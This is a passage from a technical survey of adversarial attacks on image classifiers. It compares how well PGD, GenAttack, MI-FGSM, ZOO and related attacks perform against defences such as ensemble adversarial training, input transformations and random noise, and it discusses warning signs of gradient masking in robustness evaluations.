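| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest of five input transformations | Over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A network that combined this encoding with adversarial training was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, which did not use the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not resist a stronger one.

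Two of the defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the new study could not refute the robustness claimed for it. The other was a variant of adversarial training, for which much less robustness was claimed.

### A query attack as a check on PGD

An attacker with the weights can also run any query attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as GenAttack or the bandit attack. If either of them fools more images than PGD at the same budget, PGD has missed adversarial examples, perhaps because the gradient did not point toward them.

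The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed a similar warning sign. Images transferred from another adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67% without any access to the defended network, while the white-box attack, which had full access, reduced it only to 80%.

The check works only if both attacks use the same images, norm and budget. Their goals can differ if GenAttack has the harder one. If targeted GenAttack fools more images than untargeted PGD, the warning is especially strong, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. If untargeted GenAttack beats targeted PGD, the reason may be only that GenAttack had the easier goal.

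The size of the gap also matters. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack beat the improved versions of PGD by only two points. PGD missed some images, but its gradients were clearly useful on others. A bad PGD step size can also cause a gap. The next step is to change PGD's loss, add restarts or apply BPDA, and see whether the gap closes.

A query attack that does worse than PGD does not clear the model, because it may simply have run out of queries. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

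- a single gradient step does better than many;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.

The last sign is easy to check because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On ten equally common classes, no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy. If a model seems to keep 60% at that budget, the attack has failed.

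RobustBench reduces the risk of masking through its entry rules. Models must in general have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when they classify an image and contain no optimisation loop. These rules roughly match the three causes in the 2018 study. They make AutoAttack's results more reliable, but the ranking therefore offers no evidence about randomised defences.

### MI-FGSM and GenAttack on the same defended network

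Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on adversarial images computed on other, fixed networks as well as on the network itself, mainly to resist transfer attacks. Dong et al. and Alzantot et al. both attacked ens4, a version of Inception v3 trained this way.

| Attack | Access | Goal | ℓ∞ budget | Success on ens4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Inception v3 as surrogate | Untargeted | 0.063 | 15.2% |
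| MI-FGSM | Six surrogates | Untargeted | 0.063 | 40.3% |
| ZOO | Scores of ens4 | Targeted | About 0.05 | 6% |
| GenAttack | Scores of ens4 | Targeted | 0.05 | 95% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Weights of ens4 | Targeted | About 0.05 | 100% |

MI-FGSM's budget of 0.063 is the same 16/255 used in its other tests. With Inception v3 as its only surrogate, it fooled ens4 less than a third as often as it fooled undefended Inception v4, so the defence worked well against a single undefended surrogate. The best single surrogate, ResNet-152, raised the rate to 21.7%. The attack with six surrogates took 20 steps, and two of the six had, like ens4, undergone ensemble adversarial training. Dong and colleagues did not test six undefended surrogates, so the gain could come from the number of surrogates or from the two defended ones.

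Momentum still helped, since I-FGSM, which lacks it, succeeded on only 18.7% of images with the same six surrogates. The momentum attack also did better with a looser limit on changes, succeeding on 66.5% of images under an ℓ2 limit wide enough to include every image the ℓ∞ budget allowed.

GenAttack used a median of 21,966 queries to reach its 95% success rate, about twice as many as it needed on undefended Inception v3. MI-FGSM sent no queries to ens4, but its task was otherwise easier because any wrong label counted as a success and its perturbation limit was a quarter larger. MI-FGSM was tested on 1,000 images and GenAttack on 100, but the 55-point gap is too large to be explained by chance.

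The comparison mainly shows how much access to the target model helps an attacker. GenAttack without its two refinements succeeded on 93% of images, with a median of 163,995 queries. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which uses the model's weights, succeeded on all of them. Ensemble adversarial training makes it harder to use other networks to find a perturbation that works on the target, but it does little against an attacker who can try images on the model and adjust them.

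ZOO's 6% success rate shows that an attack needs an efficient search as well as access to scores. Since ZOO mostly failed even on undefended Inception v3, its result is poor evidence that ens4 resists gradient estimation. Alzantot and colleagues tested neither NES nor the bandit attack on ens4, so their comparison does not establish that evolution works better on this model than a good gradient estimate.

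### Rounding, compression and randomised reconstruction

Alzantot and colleagues also ran GenAttack against three defences that alter the image before classification. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail by rounding the strengths of patterns within small blocks of the image. Total variance minimisation (TVM) drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest.

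| Defence | Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| JPEG | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| TVM | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| None | ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

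Even with three times the budget, GenAttack succeeded less often against the JPEG defence than it did without a defence, so the JPEG results are weaker than they look. The study does not report the success rate against JPEG at 0.05.

TVM gives a different score each time it processes the same image, so Alzantot and colleagues averaged 32 queries for every fitness value. This averaging accounts for most of the query count of 5,888 × 32. They counted an attack as successful only if the image received the target label three times in a row. This test is not very strict if the attack can repeat it. An image that gets the target label 30% of the time has a 2.7% chance of passing a single test, but a 94% chance of passing at least one of 100 tests.

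TVM was also a poor defence in this experiment because, without retraining, it cut the network's accuracy on unmodified images from 80% to 40%. We therefore can't tell from this result how GenAttack would fare against a randomised model that people might use. A white-box attacker has less trouble with all three transformations. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over the randomness and reached a 100% targeted success rate on ImageNet, although they measured the perturbation in a different norm.

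### Can gradient estimates cope with non-differentiable defences?

ZOO, NES and AutoZOOM can in principle be applied to models with non-differentiable input transformations, because a finite difference needs only two scores. The smoothed loss that NES uses has a gradient even if the classifier contains a rounding step. This contradicts the claim by Alzantot and colleagues that the three attacks "cannot be directly applied when non-differentiable input transformations exist".

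The paper's experiments also contradict the claim. Alzantot and colleagues tested ZOO against bit-depth reduction and JPEG on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 8% and 0% of images, respectively. ZOO's success rate was low even without a defence, which shows that much of its failure was not caused by rounding.

Small probes are still a problem. If the three-pixel classifier rounds its inputs to the nearest tenth, moving the first pixel up or down by 0.01 from 0.5 leaves the margin unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving it by 0.06 changes the rounded value to 0.6 or 0.4. The estimated slope is then 3.3 instead of the true 2, but its sign is correct, which is enough for an ℓ∞ step.

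ZOO is especially vulnerable because it probes one value at a time, and rounding usually removes a small change to a single value. NES changes all values at once. If bit-depth reduction leaves 32 levels, two opposite NES probes with σ = 0.001 would put about 5% of the values on different levels, assuming the values are spread evenly between levels. On Inception v3, that is more than 13,000 values, so the two scores will usually differ. The estimate is noisier than without rounding, but an attacker can improve it with larger probes. The ZOO results cannot show whether NES or the bandit attack would then need more queries than GenAttack, so this would have to be tested.

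### Random noise in the model

A model can add fresh noise to every image it receives, which disturbs the comparisons that query attacks depend on. A white-box attacker can average the noise away. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They reached a 100% targeted success rate against random resizing and padding, even when an image had to fool the classifier in ten out of ten trials. MI-FGSM on a surrogate doesn't query the target, so noise affects only how reliably the finished image works.

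Random noise in the model's input increases the number of queries the bandit attack needs, and the increase can be roughly estimated. Suppose the model adds independent normal noise with standard deviation ν to every pixel value, and the loss is nearly linear over such small distances. The noise then changes the difference between two losses by about √2 · ν‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. If this error is ρ times the typical difference the attacker wants to measure, the attack needs about 1 + ρ² times as many queries as it would without noise to estimate the gradient equally accurately.

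The table applies this formula to the bandit attack's published ℓ∞ settings on Inception v3. The tile column assumes that the gradient averaged within each tile has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true gradient. All the figures are estimates.

| Noise ν | Extra factor without tiles | Extra factor with tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 1,300 | 5 |

Tiles help because the attacker shifts 36 neighbouring pixels together, and the effects of these shifts on the loss tend to add up. The model's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so its effects partly cancel. The published ℓ2 settings use probes a thousand times smaller. At that size, noise of 0.001 would multiply the number of queries by about 40,000, even with tiles. An attacker who notices the noise would have to use larger probes.

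The bandit attack doesn't need to repeat its queries, because random errors partly cancel in its running gradient estimate. Under the same linear assumption, measuring a new direction always improves the estimate more than remeasuring an old one. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

GenAttack has the same advantage under noise as with rounded scores, because its images differ more than the bandit attack's probes. At a budget of 0.05, its early mutations have a root mean square of about 0.008 over all values, so noise of 0.001 hardly affects the ranking. After many plateaus, the mutations shrink to about 0.0014, and noise of 0.01 could then hide their effect. The coarse grid helps with this in the same way as tiles do. Averaging 32 queries cuts the error by a factor of 5.7.

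Noise also affects which images GenAttack keeps. If the attacker stores the elite's score, as the published query count assumes, an image that noise scored too highly can stay at the top for many generations. The released code rescores the elite each generation, so such an image can lose its place. Selection can also magnify errors. At a temperature of 0.3, overestimating an image's fitness by 0.3 makes it 2.7 times as likely to become a parent, relative to the other images.

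Averaging works only against random errors, so it does not help against the deterministic distortion of scores that Javeri and colleagues proposed in 2026.
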